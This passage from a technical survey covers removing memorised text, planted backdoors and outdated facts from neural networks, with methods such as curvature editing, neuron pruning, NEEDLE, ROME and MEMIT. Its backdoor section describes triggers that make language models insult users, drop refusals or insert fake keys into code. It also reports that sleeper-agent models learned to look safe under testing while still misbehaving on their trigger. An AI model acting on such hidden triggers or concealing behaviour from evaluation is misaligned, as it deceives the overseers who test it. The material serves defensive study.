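Earlier research had linked memorisation with *high* curvature. A memorised passage depends on exact weights, so a small change to them makes the loss on that passage rise sharply. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, which reverses the relationship. Suppose one direction in the weights serves only to recite a single passage. Its curvature is 500 on that passage and zero on 9,999 others, so its average is 0.05. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 2 on every example, so its average is 40 times higher, although no single example depends on it strongly.

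Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and spare widely used mechanisms. It could also remove rare facts or specialised calculations, because low average curvature shows only that few examples in the sample depend on a direction.

### The curvature method step by step

A full table of curvature has one row and one column for every weight. A matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 entries has 44 million weights, so its table would have nearly two quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces this table with two much smaller ones. It assumes that the inputs to a matrix are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. The edit then has six steps:

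1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. At each weight matrix W, record the vector a that enters the matrix and the vector g of gradients at its output. The gradients give the rate at which the loss changes with each output entry.
2. Average these into two covariance matrices, A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ. A describes the directions in which the inputs vary most, and G the output directions to which the loss is most sensitive.
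3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. For A, these are directions vⱼ at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue μⱼ, the average squared size of the inputs along it. For G, they are directions uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ.
4. Rewrite W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Each component reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction.
5. Give each component a curvature mass, λᵢ × μⱼ.
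6. Keep the components with the greatest mass until they account for a chosen share of the total, set all other Cᵢⱼ to zero, and rebuild the matrix.

For example, a matrix with two input directions (eigenvalues 9 and 1) and two output directions (eigenvalues 8 and 2) has four components, with masses of 72, 18, 8 and 2. If the threshold is 60% of the total mass, only the component with a mass of 72 survives, so a 60% threshold can remove far more than 40% of the components.

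The edit changes nearly every entry of the stored matrix, but it is still ablation because the surviving components keep their original values. It has no retain term, so only the ranking protects other abilities.

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text activates the flat directions more than other text does. In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature was 23% more active on memorised passages, while the tenth with the highest curvature was 26% more active on other text.

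### What the edited model could still recite

The edit changed the matrices through which the feed-forward blocks read the residual stream in three of OLMo-2 7B's 32 layers, and kept 60% of the curvature mass. One test used passages from the training corpus, with a 64-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. The other used historical quotations that had not been used to tune either method, and checked only the last eight tokens of each.

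| Version | Corpus passages recited exactly (%) | Unseen quotations recited exactly (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |

The curvature edit removed far more of the famous quotations than BalancedSubnet did, at a similar perplexity. This is an advantage for a developer who wants less recitation of every kind, but not for one who must remove a single book and leave famous quotations alone. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its main text treats forgetting the quotations as success, while an appendix says that they test whether a method preserves knowledge outside its target.

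Recitation followed a similar pattern in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, but BalancedSubnet had the lower perplexity there (25.4 against 26.5). The results also do not show that curvature is essential. Removing the weakest singular directions, which are computed from the weights alone, reduced recitation in the 7B model to 17.5% of the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49.

Sample outputs show damage from BalancedSubnet that its perplexity does not reflect. For seven of ten randomly chosen memorised prompts, the model edited with BalancedSubnet kept repeating the word "measure". It sometimes did the same on everyday prompts, answering that the opposite of up is down and then writing "measure" until the sample ended. The curvature edit produced varied and mostly readable continuations. In the memorised samples, it replaced a standard web-page notice with a similar one but still recited a Bible verse.

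A test on image classifiers gives clearer evidence that the curvature edit removes memorisation in particular. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a classifier can learn only by memorising them. The edit reduced the share of these images given their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given the correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A classifier trained without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by memorising them.

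### Correct reasoning with a wrong sum

The language model's losses differed greatly by task. Merullo and colleagues express each score after the edit as a share of the original:

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages | 3–16% |

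One GSM8K problem shows the damage to arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both calculate that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and write 20 + 80 + 160 as the final step. The original model gives the correct answer, 260, but the edited model gives 220. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the research, attributes most of the drop in mathematics test scores to errors of this kind.

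Other results fit that explanation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score hardly changed. In the edited layers, simple sums also activated the low-curvature directions more than ordinary text did. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that little other text uses. The edit would damage both, so the results don't show which is correct.

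Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It changed by only a few points on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the rarest, such as the head of a company. The ranking by rarity is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, a quiz of well-known facts would miss most of this loss.

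The evidence that the edit can *improve* logical reasoning is weak. The 106% figure comes from Boolean expressions, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so the gain is 12 more correct answers and is hard to distinguish from noise. In the example offered as an improvement, the edited model reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out. It evaluates "False or not True" as true, then groups the expression in the wrong order.

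### Which method did less damage

Merullo and colleagues also ran BalancedSubnet through the benchmarks, and the curvature edit did worse on facts and arithmetic. All scores are percentages:

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
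| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Sorting words | 13.6 | 13.6 | 0.4 |
| Judging statements about sports | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Big-Bench Hard, average | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

The two methods removed similar amounts of the corpus text, but the curvature edit lowered the TriviaQA score by 13 points, compared with one point for BalancedSubnet. On multistep arithmetic, the model with the curvature edit kept 40% of its original score, well below the 66–74% range given for mathematics. BalancedSubnet lowered scores by 13 points on sorting words and 18 on judging statements about sports, tasks that the curvature edit barely affected. On another test of facts, the paper reports a score of 0.268 for BalancedSubnet and 74.855 for the original model, which could mean a collapse in performance or a mistake in the units.

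These differences don't show up in the Big-Bench Hard averages, which are only about a point apart. A developer who needs accurate recall and arithmetic would do better with BalancedSubnet, if the repeated "measure" is tolerable. The curvature edit suits a model that works from supplied documents and can leave arithmetic to a calculator. Goodfire describes its own method as not yet mature and sometimes heavy-handed.

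Neither the curvature edit nor BalancedSubnet is certain to delete a passage. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompt within a passage, the average length of exact recitation roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. They did not test whether further training brings memorised text back, but they expect that it would tend to.

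### Follow-up work in 2026

The closest independent test is *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026), which used networks small enough to compute each layer's curvature exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. An image classifier had memorised 500 images of pure noise with random labels. When the researchers kept only the 45 or so directions of highest curvature in its first layer, accuracy on real images stayed close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. In the last layer, both accuracies rose and fell together, so no cut could lower one without lowering the other.

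The result also depended on the data used to measure curvature. In a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, the separation across the whole network was clear when Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, but it broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on a sample of the model's training text, which may contain memorised passages, so a cleaned sample might improve their edit. Nobody has yet shown this for a large language model, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold at larger scale.

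Their mathematical model offers a reason for the loss of rare knowledge. It describes a linear predictor with r useful features and d features of pure noise, fitted to n examples. If the noise features have a variance of 1, a useful feature blends into the noise when its own variance is below

1 + √(d/(n − r)).

With 100 noise features and n − r = 400, the limit is 1.5, so a useful feature with a variance of 1.4 would be partly lost when the low-curvature directions are cut, even though it carries more signal than any noise feature. A fact that appears in few training examples might be lost in the same way, though the model is too simple to establish this for OLMo.

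Bernstein and colleagues also tried to remove one memorised image at a time. Cutting the nine directions most important to a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set from 100% to 75.6%. Memorised items therefore share some directions, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the rest.

An outside project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, set out to repeat the edit on OLMo-2 1B but lists only the figures expected from the original paper. It sensibly proposes ranking components by their curvature mass multiplied by the square of their size, Cᵢⱼ². The original rule ignores size, so it may keep a component that contributes almost nothing. By the formula for curvature, the loss caused by deleting a component depends on both its curvature and its size.

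*CurvDelta* (2026) uses the same geometry for targeted editing. It confines every weight change during unlearning to low-curvature directions, to limit the effect on the model's other behaviour, and reports retention close to that of a retrained model on TOFU and MUSE. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that arithmetic and rare facts depend on those same directions, so this approach may damage them and they need separate tests.

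Ablation and editing can also be hard to distinguish. *AI Engram* (2026) derives a case in which deleting a memory component from a weight matrix gives exactly the same result as one curvature-adjusted training step on the forget set. The proof assumes that the K-FAC approximation of curvature holds and that the loss is equally sensitive to every output direction. Real networks meet neither condition exactly.

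A network that has almost entirely stopped reciting a memorised text can still contain traces of it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) applied MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts, to a small model that had memorised nine passages. The probability of recalling the memorised text fell from 0.98 to below 0.0001, and perplexity rose from 1.40 to 1.90. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, still identified memorised text with 100% accuracy. Suppressing that signal as well reduced the probe's accuracy to 66% but raised perplexity to 8.67, about six times the original.

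## Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a response that somebody deliberately trains into a network and ties to a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd word in a prompt. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. People who download a finished model or pay an outside firm to train one are most at risk.

Backdoors are useful for comparing removal methods because the experimenters plant the unwanted behaviour themselves. They know exactly what it is, can switch it on and off, and can keep a clean version of the model for comparison. Researchers evaluate a repair by its attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, excluding inputs for which that output is correct anyway. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A good repair brings the attack success rate close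 to zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

### Pruning idle neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced three known backdoors. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. A speech recogniser mistook each spoken digit for the next one when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic sign detector misread any sign with a Post-it note on it. The traffic sign backdoor has no target output, so its success rate is the relative fall in accuracy, 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs).

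Many neurons in these networks activated only on triggered inputs. The defender can run clean inputs through the network, rank the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and prune the least active first. The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. Further pruning disables the backdoor, then starts to reduce clean accuracy. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. When the defender stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the backdoor's success rate had dropped from almost 100% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

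A backdoor can also work without idle neurons, by depending on how strongly a neuron responds or on suppressing a neuron that clean inputs activate. Pruning failed when Liu and colleagues tested it on networks whose backdoors shared neurons with ordinary recognition. For faces, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. For speech, lowering the backdoor's success rate to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the backdoor used idle neurons.

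Fine-tuning on clean examples should have the opposite weakness. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training example activates it, so a backdoor in idle neurons should survive. Fine-pruning does both: it prunes the idle neurons, then fine-tunes what is left. Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent:

| Network and location of backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
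|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, idle neurons | 100 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.8 |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8 / 97.4 | 0 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.7 |
| Speech, idle neurons | 77.0 / 99.0 | 43.5 / 99.0 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78.0 / 98.8 | 52.0 / 98.8 | 0 / 98.6 |
| Traffic signs, idle neurons | 99.1 / 84.9 | 92.1 / 85.7 | 28.8 / 87.3 |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 89.9 / 82.0 | 41.9 / 87.2 | 36.6 / 87.4 |

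Fine-pruning never lowered accuracy on clean inputs by more than 0.2 points. The idle-neuron explanation only partly fits the results, however. It implies that fine-tuning alone should remove backdoors from shared neurons but not from idle ones. In fact, fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor from idle neurons and left two-thirds of the speech backdoor in shared neurons.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

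In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances, rather than neurons that are idle. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to one, choosing the factors that most increase the loss on clean images. Under this disturbance, a backdoored network misclassifies more images than a clean one, mostly as the attacker's target class, even though no image contains the trigger. The disturbance apparently activates the backdoor's neurons, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

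The method then trains a mask with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, to minimise

α × (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean images under the worst disturbance).

Neurons whose number ends below 0.2 are cut, and nothing else changes, so this is ablation without any repair by retraining. The main tests used ResNet-18, an image classifier with 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights, and only 500 clean images. These are averages over six attacks, calculated from the paper's results:

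| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 94.0 |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 12.4 | 90.5 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 3.0 | 87.0 |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3 | 92.0 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.2 | 92.5 |

On this test, the stronger fine-tuning removed nearly as much of the backdoor as Adversarial Neuron Pruning, but it lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, compared with 1.5 for pruning. Fine-tuning on so few images probably overwrites general features with ones that fit only those images.

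The choice of neurons to remove mattered more than the number removed. Against one attack, removing 233 neurons left the attack with a success rate of 0.5%. A more aggressive search for the worst disturbance led to the removal of 296 neurons but left a success rate of 31.3%, because it made too many neurons unrelated to the backdoor look like part of it.

The inventors of these methods ran these tests themselves. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise papers on backdoors for usually comparing a new method with few others, on few models and datasets. Their benchmark combines 20 attacks and 32 defences in one framework, with 11,492 pairings of attack and defence. They divide the repairs for trained models into those that change the network's structure, mostly by pruning, and those that tune its weights.

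A separate evaluation of pruning and fine-tuning, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), found weaker results for pruning. Adversarial Neuron Pruning did about as well as fine-pruning, with more variation in attack success, so the large lead in Wu and Wang's table did not carry over to a wider set of tests. Two later methods designed to improve on Adversarial Neuron Pruning did worse. These results suggest that pruning had made little progress since 2018, while two newer forms of fine-tuning, FT-SAM and SAU, beat ordinary fine-tuning.

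### Safety training and later fine-tuning

The safety training that chat models receive may not remove a planted backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which the model trains on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their exact trigger, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

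Further training does sometimes remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) followed many backdoored agents through later fine-tuning and found four outcomes: erasure, partial survival, persistence and rerouting. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which has occurred.

### Pruning in language models

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways of pruning attention heads without knowing the trigger. Ranking heads by gradient worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two other strategies worked better when it was a writing style. This makes it hard to choose a strategy, because the defender in this setting doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect.

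*ToxScreen* (2026) tested whether backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests occupy a smaller part of the model than general ability does. Removing half the attention heads cut attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their MMLU score, but this left them at 0.43 to 0.45, not far above the 0.25 that guessing would give. Counting only the part of the score above guessing, the models lost more than 40% of their academic knowledge, while attack success fell by half to two-thirds.

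A more selective method does far better. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, work on backdoors of the same kind, in four steps:

1. Search for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests. Most of the strings found are gibberish, but they work about as well as the real trigger.
2. Record each feed-forward neuron's average activation on harmful requests with such a string, and on ordinary and harmful requests without one.
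3. Pick the neurons whose activation rises sharply in both absolute and relative terms, or changes sign by a wide margin. In Llama-2-7B the rise must exceed 1 and also 25% of the normal value, so a change from 2 to 3.5 counts and a change from 8 to 9.5 doesn't.
4. Multiply the weights of those neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small number.

Across five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the average success rate of the original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. Safety fine-tuning, which did best on average among seven rival defences, left it at 22.6%. The rate after fine-tuning was 1% to 3% in Gemma and the two Qwen models but more than 50% in both Llama models. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on MT-Bench (conversation), HumanEval and a set of everyday instructions.

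The neurons stay in the model at reduced strength, despite the word "pruning" in the title. When Li and colleagues reduced their strength almost to zero, attack success stayed low but all three general scores collapsed. The neurons that respond most to the trigger evidently also contribute to ordinary tasks. The multiplier for these neurons is 0.01 in the paper's list of settings but 0.1 in its account of this test, so it isn't clear how strongly the main experiments suppressed them.

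### Ablating a direction, or editing around refusal

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, directly compared ablation with a constrained edit of the same target, which is rare in this field. They planted backdoors in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B that made the models insult the user, refuse a harmless request, or insert a fake secret key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a line stating the year. They assumed that the defender knows the trigger.

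The difference between the model's average internal state with and without the trigger gives a backdoor direction b. Plain ablation removes b from everything the attention and feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream. Unfortunately b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so ablation weakens refusal too. The NEEDLE method first finds four refusal directions. It takes u, the part of b at right angles to all four, and replaces each output matrix W with

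W − u(bᵀW)/(u·u).

The new matrix writes nothing along b, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. Suppose b is (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a block would have written (1, 1). Ablation turns this into (0.16, −0.12), which removes most of the refusal signal. The edit turns it into (1, −0.75), which keeps the refusal signal but changes the second coordinate more than ablation does. A second step corrects the small shifts in refusal that build up across layers.

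These are the results for the insult backdoor triggered by "BadMagic". Benchmark loss is the relative fall in the average score on five tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The last column gives the rise in harmful replies to harmful requests.

| Model and method | Attack success (%) | Benchmark loss (%) | Rise in harmful replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, direction ablated | 5.5 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
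| Gemma, one refusal direction protected | 2.0 | 0.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 3.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, direction ablated | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Ablation and targeted editing removed the backdoor almost equally well within each model, so their side effects can be compared fairly. Editing did less than half as much damage to refusal as ablation did. Scores on the general benchmarks barely differ between the two methods, so an experimenter who looked only at those scores would have concluded that ablation was harmless.

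The remaining attack success rate also overstates the backdoor's effect. The scoring counts any reply containing certain keywords as a successful attack, and 3.0% of the edited Gemma's replies contained them even without the trigger. By this test, the trigger no longer has any effect.

### Editing against retraining

Kim and colleagues also compared NEEDLE with four defences that retrain the model. CROW penalises abrupt changes in the internal state between layers. BD-VAX plants backdoors of its own in copies of the model to learn which parts to suppress, and then fine-tunes. The figures are averages over six backdoors, with Gemma first and Qwen second, and a negative loss is an improvement:

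| Method | Attack success (%) | Benchmark loss (%) | Rise in harmful replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7 / 5.0 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 4.0 / −3.7 |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | 69.3 / 65.4 | −0.8 / −2.0 | 1.4 / −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | 29.4 / 29.6 | −0.7 / −1.9 | 6.0 / 3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 / 63.3 | 14.8 / 4.5 | 19.8 / 3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 / 27.8 | −1.6 / −3.9 | 6.5 / 1.4 |

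Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted is the only other method that uses the same information as NEEDLE, but its average is misleading. It left at most 1% of the insult and refusal backdoors, whereas NEEDLE left up to 15.5%. NEEDLE completely removed the code backdoors, while fine-tuning left 84% to 92%. However, the code comparison was unfair because the two methods used different prompts. The code backdoors respond only to coding requests, but the fine-tuning used the same 100 general instructions for every attack, while NEEDLE used coding prompts for this task.

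Retraining had a clearer side effect on the refusal backdoors, where training a model to answer prompts it used to refuse raised harmful replies by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. On the insult backdoors, NEEDLE did worse than retraining in Gemma, by 5 points with one trigger and 24 with the other. In Qwen, NEEDLE did 1 point worse with "BadMagic" and 9 points better with the year.

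All these losses are relative to the backdoored model, although Kim and colleagues had the clean originals. Planting a backdoor can lower a model's scores, which may be why several retrained models improved. NEEDLE changed the output probabilities on ordinary prompts much less than retraining did, but retraining could have partly moved them back towards those of the original model.

Retraining can also include an explicit safeguard. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with models that write by filling in masked text. It uses a frozen copy of the backdoored model as a teacher and minimises

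KL(teacher without trigger‖student with trigger) + KL(teacher without trigger‖student without trigger).

The first term removes the backdoor, and the second is a retain term. The method requires no clean model or correct answers, because the backdoored model nearly always behaves well when the trigger is absent.

### How natural a planted behaviour is

Only backdoors let researchers compute the desired output by deleting a trigger from the prompt. A model that writes abuse without a trigger has no word they can delete to stop the abuse and leave everything else the same. Comparing matched prompts with and without the trigger also makes a backdoor easy to locate. In Gemma, the insult trigger moved the internal state by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction, and the words most closely associated with that direction included "stupid" and "idiots".

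The refusal backdoor is a better guide to behaviour learned in ordinary training, because the model could already refuse. Its signal was at least 100 times weaker than the insult backdoor's, and in Qwen its direction had an overlap of 0.86 out of 1 with the refusal directions. NEEDLE also removed this backdoor least well, leaving 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. An unwanted behaviour learned alongside useful ones during the original training would probably overlap with them at least as much.

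Planting a backdoor after a model has been trained could also make the backdoor unusually easy to remove. Kim and colleagues added theirs to finished models with at most a few thousand examples, mainly through small low-rank updates. When they planted the insult backdoor by training all the weights, NEEDLE still reduced its success rate from 100% to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen, so the low-rank updates don't fully explain why removal worked. They acknowledge that their backdoors don't represent unwanted behaviour that arises naturally, and they did not test whether further training restores a removed backdoor.

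## Facts rewritten one after another

A fact such as the capital of Ireland is harder to locate than a planted backdoor because it has no trigger that switches it on and off. The model learned it from ordinary text, along with thousands of similar facts that use many of the same neurons and directions. Facts also go out of date in large numbers, so a developer who corrects one will probably have to correct many more. Each edit may do too little damage to measure, but hundreds of them together can ruin a model.

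### Zeroing knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to erase facts by ablation. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and asked for each fact with about nine differently worded prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w in 20 steps and computed

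w × (the average rate at which the probability of the right answer rises with the activation).

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored high on most of a fact's prompts, because a neuron that scores high on only one prompt probably responds to its wording rather than to the fact. This left about four of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons per fact. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These neurons influence the model's recall of the fact but don't hold all of it. A 29% fall turns a probability of 0.50 into about 0.36, so the right answer may still be the most likely one.

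For a stronger effect, Dai and colleagues targeted whole relations that often involve personal data. For each relation, they found the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set those neurons' output weights to zero.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
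| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Place of work | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

Other relations lost little, with perplexity rising by 1% to 10%, but the removal itself was weak. For the relations with the highest perplexity, BERT's predictions were poor even before the removal. It gave the right birthplace a typical probability of about 1 in 1,450, so there was little to erase. Its predictions were best for citizenship, where the removal lowered the typical probability only from 3.6% to 2.6%.

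Later research questioned whether a fact is stored in only a few neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reviews evidence that facts are spread over many neurons and that two wordings of the same question can activate different ones. Its experiments split the activations into finer features. Erasing private facts through these features scored about 0.8 for effectiveness, compared with 0.65 for neurons, and raised perplexity less.

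### The rank-one edit

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by adding word vectors to the output weights of about four neurons, but the new answer was the model's top prediction only 34% of the time. A year later, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much more reliable edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

Meng and colleagues first used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. They then ran the noisy prompt again with one internal vector restored to its normal value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that vector carried information about the fact. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability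 of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers accounted for most of this effect, so Meng and colleagues chose one of those blocks to edit.

Let W be the matrix through which the block writes to the residual stream. Its input is the list of the block's neuron activations, which they call a key, k. Its output, v = Wk, is a value. An edit has three steps:

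1. **Find the key.** Place the subject's name after about 50 short random texts, record the activations at the name's last token, and average them. The result is k*.
2. **Find the value.** Leave the weights alone and search by gradient descent for an output vector v* that makes the model give the new answer. A KL term discourages changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a".
3. **Change the matrix.** Find a matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk* = v* and changes the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible.

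The third step has an exact solution. Write Ŵ = W + D, and let r = v* − Wk* be the change that the edit must make to the target's output, so that Dk* = r. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys of ordinary text. The edit moves their outputs by DK, and the sum of the squares of all these movements is

trace(DCDᵀ), where C = KKᵀ.

Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. To minimise this sum under the condition Dk* = r, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier for each entry of r and collects them in a column vector Λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives DC = Λk*ᵀ, so D = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Multiplying by k* and using the condition gives Λ = r / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The edited matrix is therefore

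Ŵ = W + r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The edit also moves the output for any other key k by the same vector r, multiplied by (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). The matrix C keeps this multiple small for common keys by allowing it to be larger for rare ones.

The earlier example in two dimensions shows the effect. The target key is (1,0), the edit must move its output by r = (−1,1), and the bystander is (0.6,0.8). If C is the identity, the bystander's output moves by 0.85. Now suppose that the sample contains (1,0) and (0,1) once each and the bystander nine times. Then

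C = [[4.24, 4.32], [4.32, 6.76]],

and the edit adds (−1,1) multiplied by (first coordinate − 0.64 × second coordinate). The bystander moves by only 0.13. But the output for (0,1), which stayed still before, now moves by 0.90.

### What a single edit costs

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one. These are the results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

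| Method | New answer preferred | Same, on reworded prompts | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME and both kinds of fine-tuning changed nearly every targeted answer, so their effects on neighbouring facts can be compared fairly. ROME harmed those facts the least. However, fifteen volunteers found text from the ROME-edited model somewhat less fluent than text from the model with limited fine-tuning, a loss that did not show up in the automatic scores.

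The neighbouring facts in CounterFact concern other subjects, so after the edit to Pierre Curie, the test might include a question about the physicist Robert Millikan. Judging by the formula, other facts about Curie himself are probably more likely to be damaged. ROME takes its key from the last token of his name, before the model has processed the rest of the question, so a question about his birthplace uses nearly the same key as one about his work. Only the KL term in the second step protects those other facts, and it covers a single prompt.

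Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, measured this loss on 100 edits, restoring the weights after each one. Qwen2.5-7B's score for preserving unrelated facts about the edited subject fell from 0.37 before any edit to 0.11 after a single ROME edit. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, the score fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Putting the new fact in Qwen's prompt instead of editing its weights gave a score of 0.41. A single rank-one edit can therefore seriously damage other facts about the edited subject even when a test on other subjects shows almost no damage.

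### Many facts in one update

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method that *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer it balances two aims: moving the new keys to their new values and leaving the old keys where they were. Let the columns of K now be the new keys and those of M their target values, and let C describe the existing keys as before. MEMIT minimises

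(squared distance between (W + D)K and M) + trace(DCDᵀ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives D(C + KKᵀ) = (M − WK)Kᵀ, and hence the update that *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) also gives:

D = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

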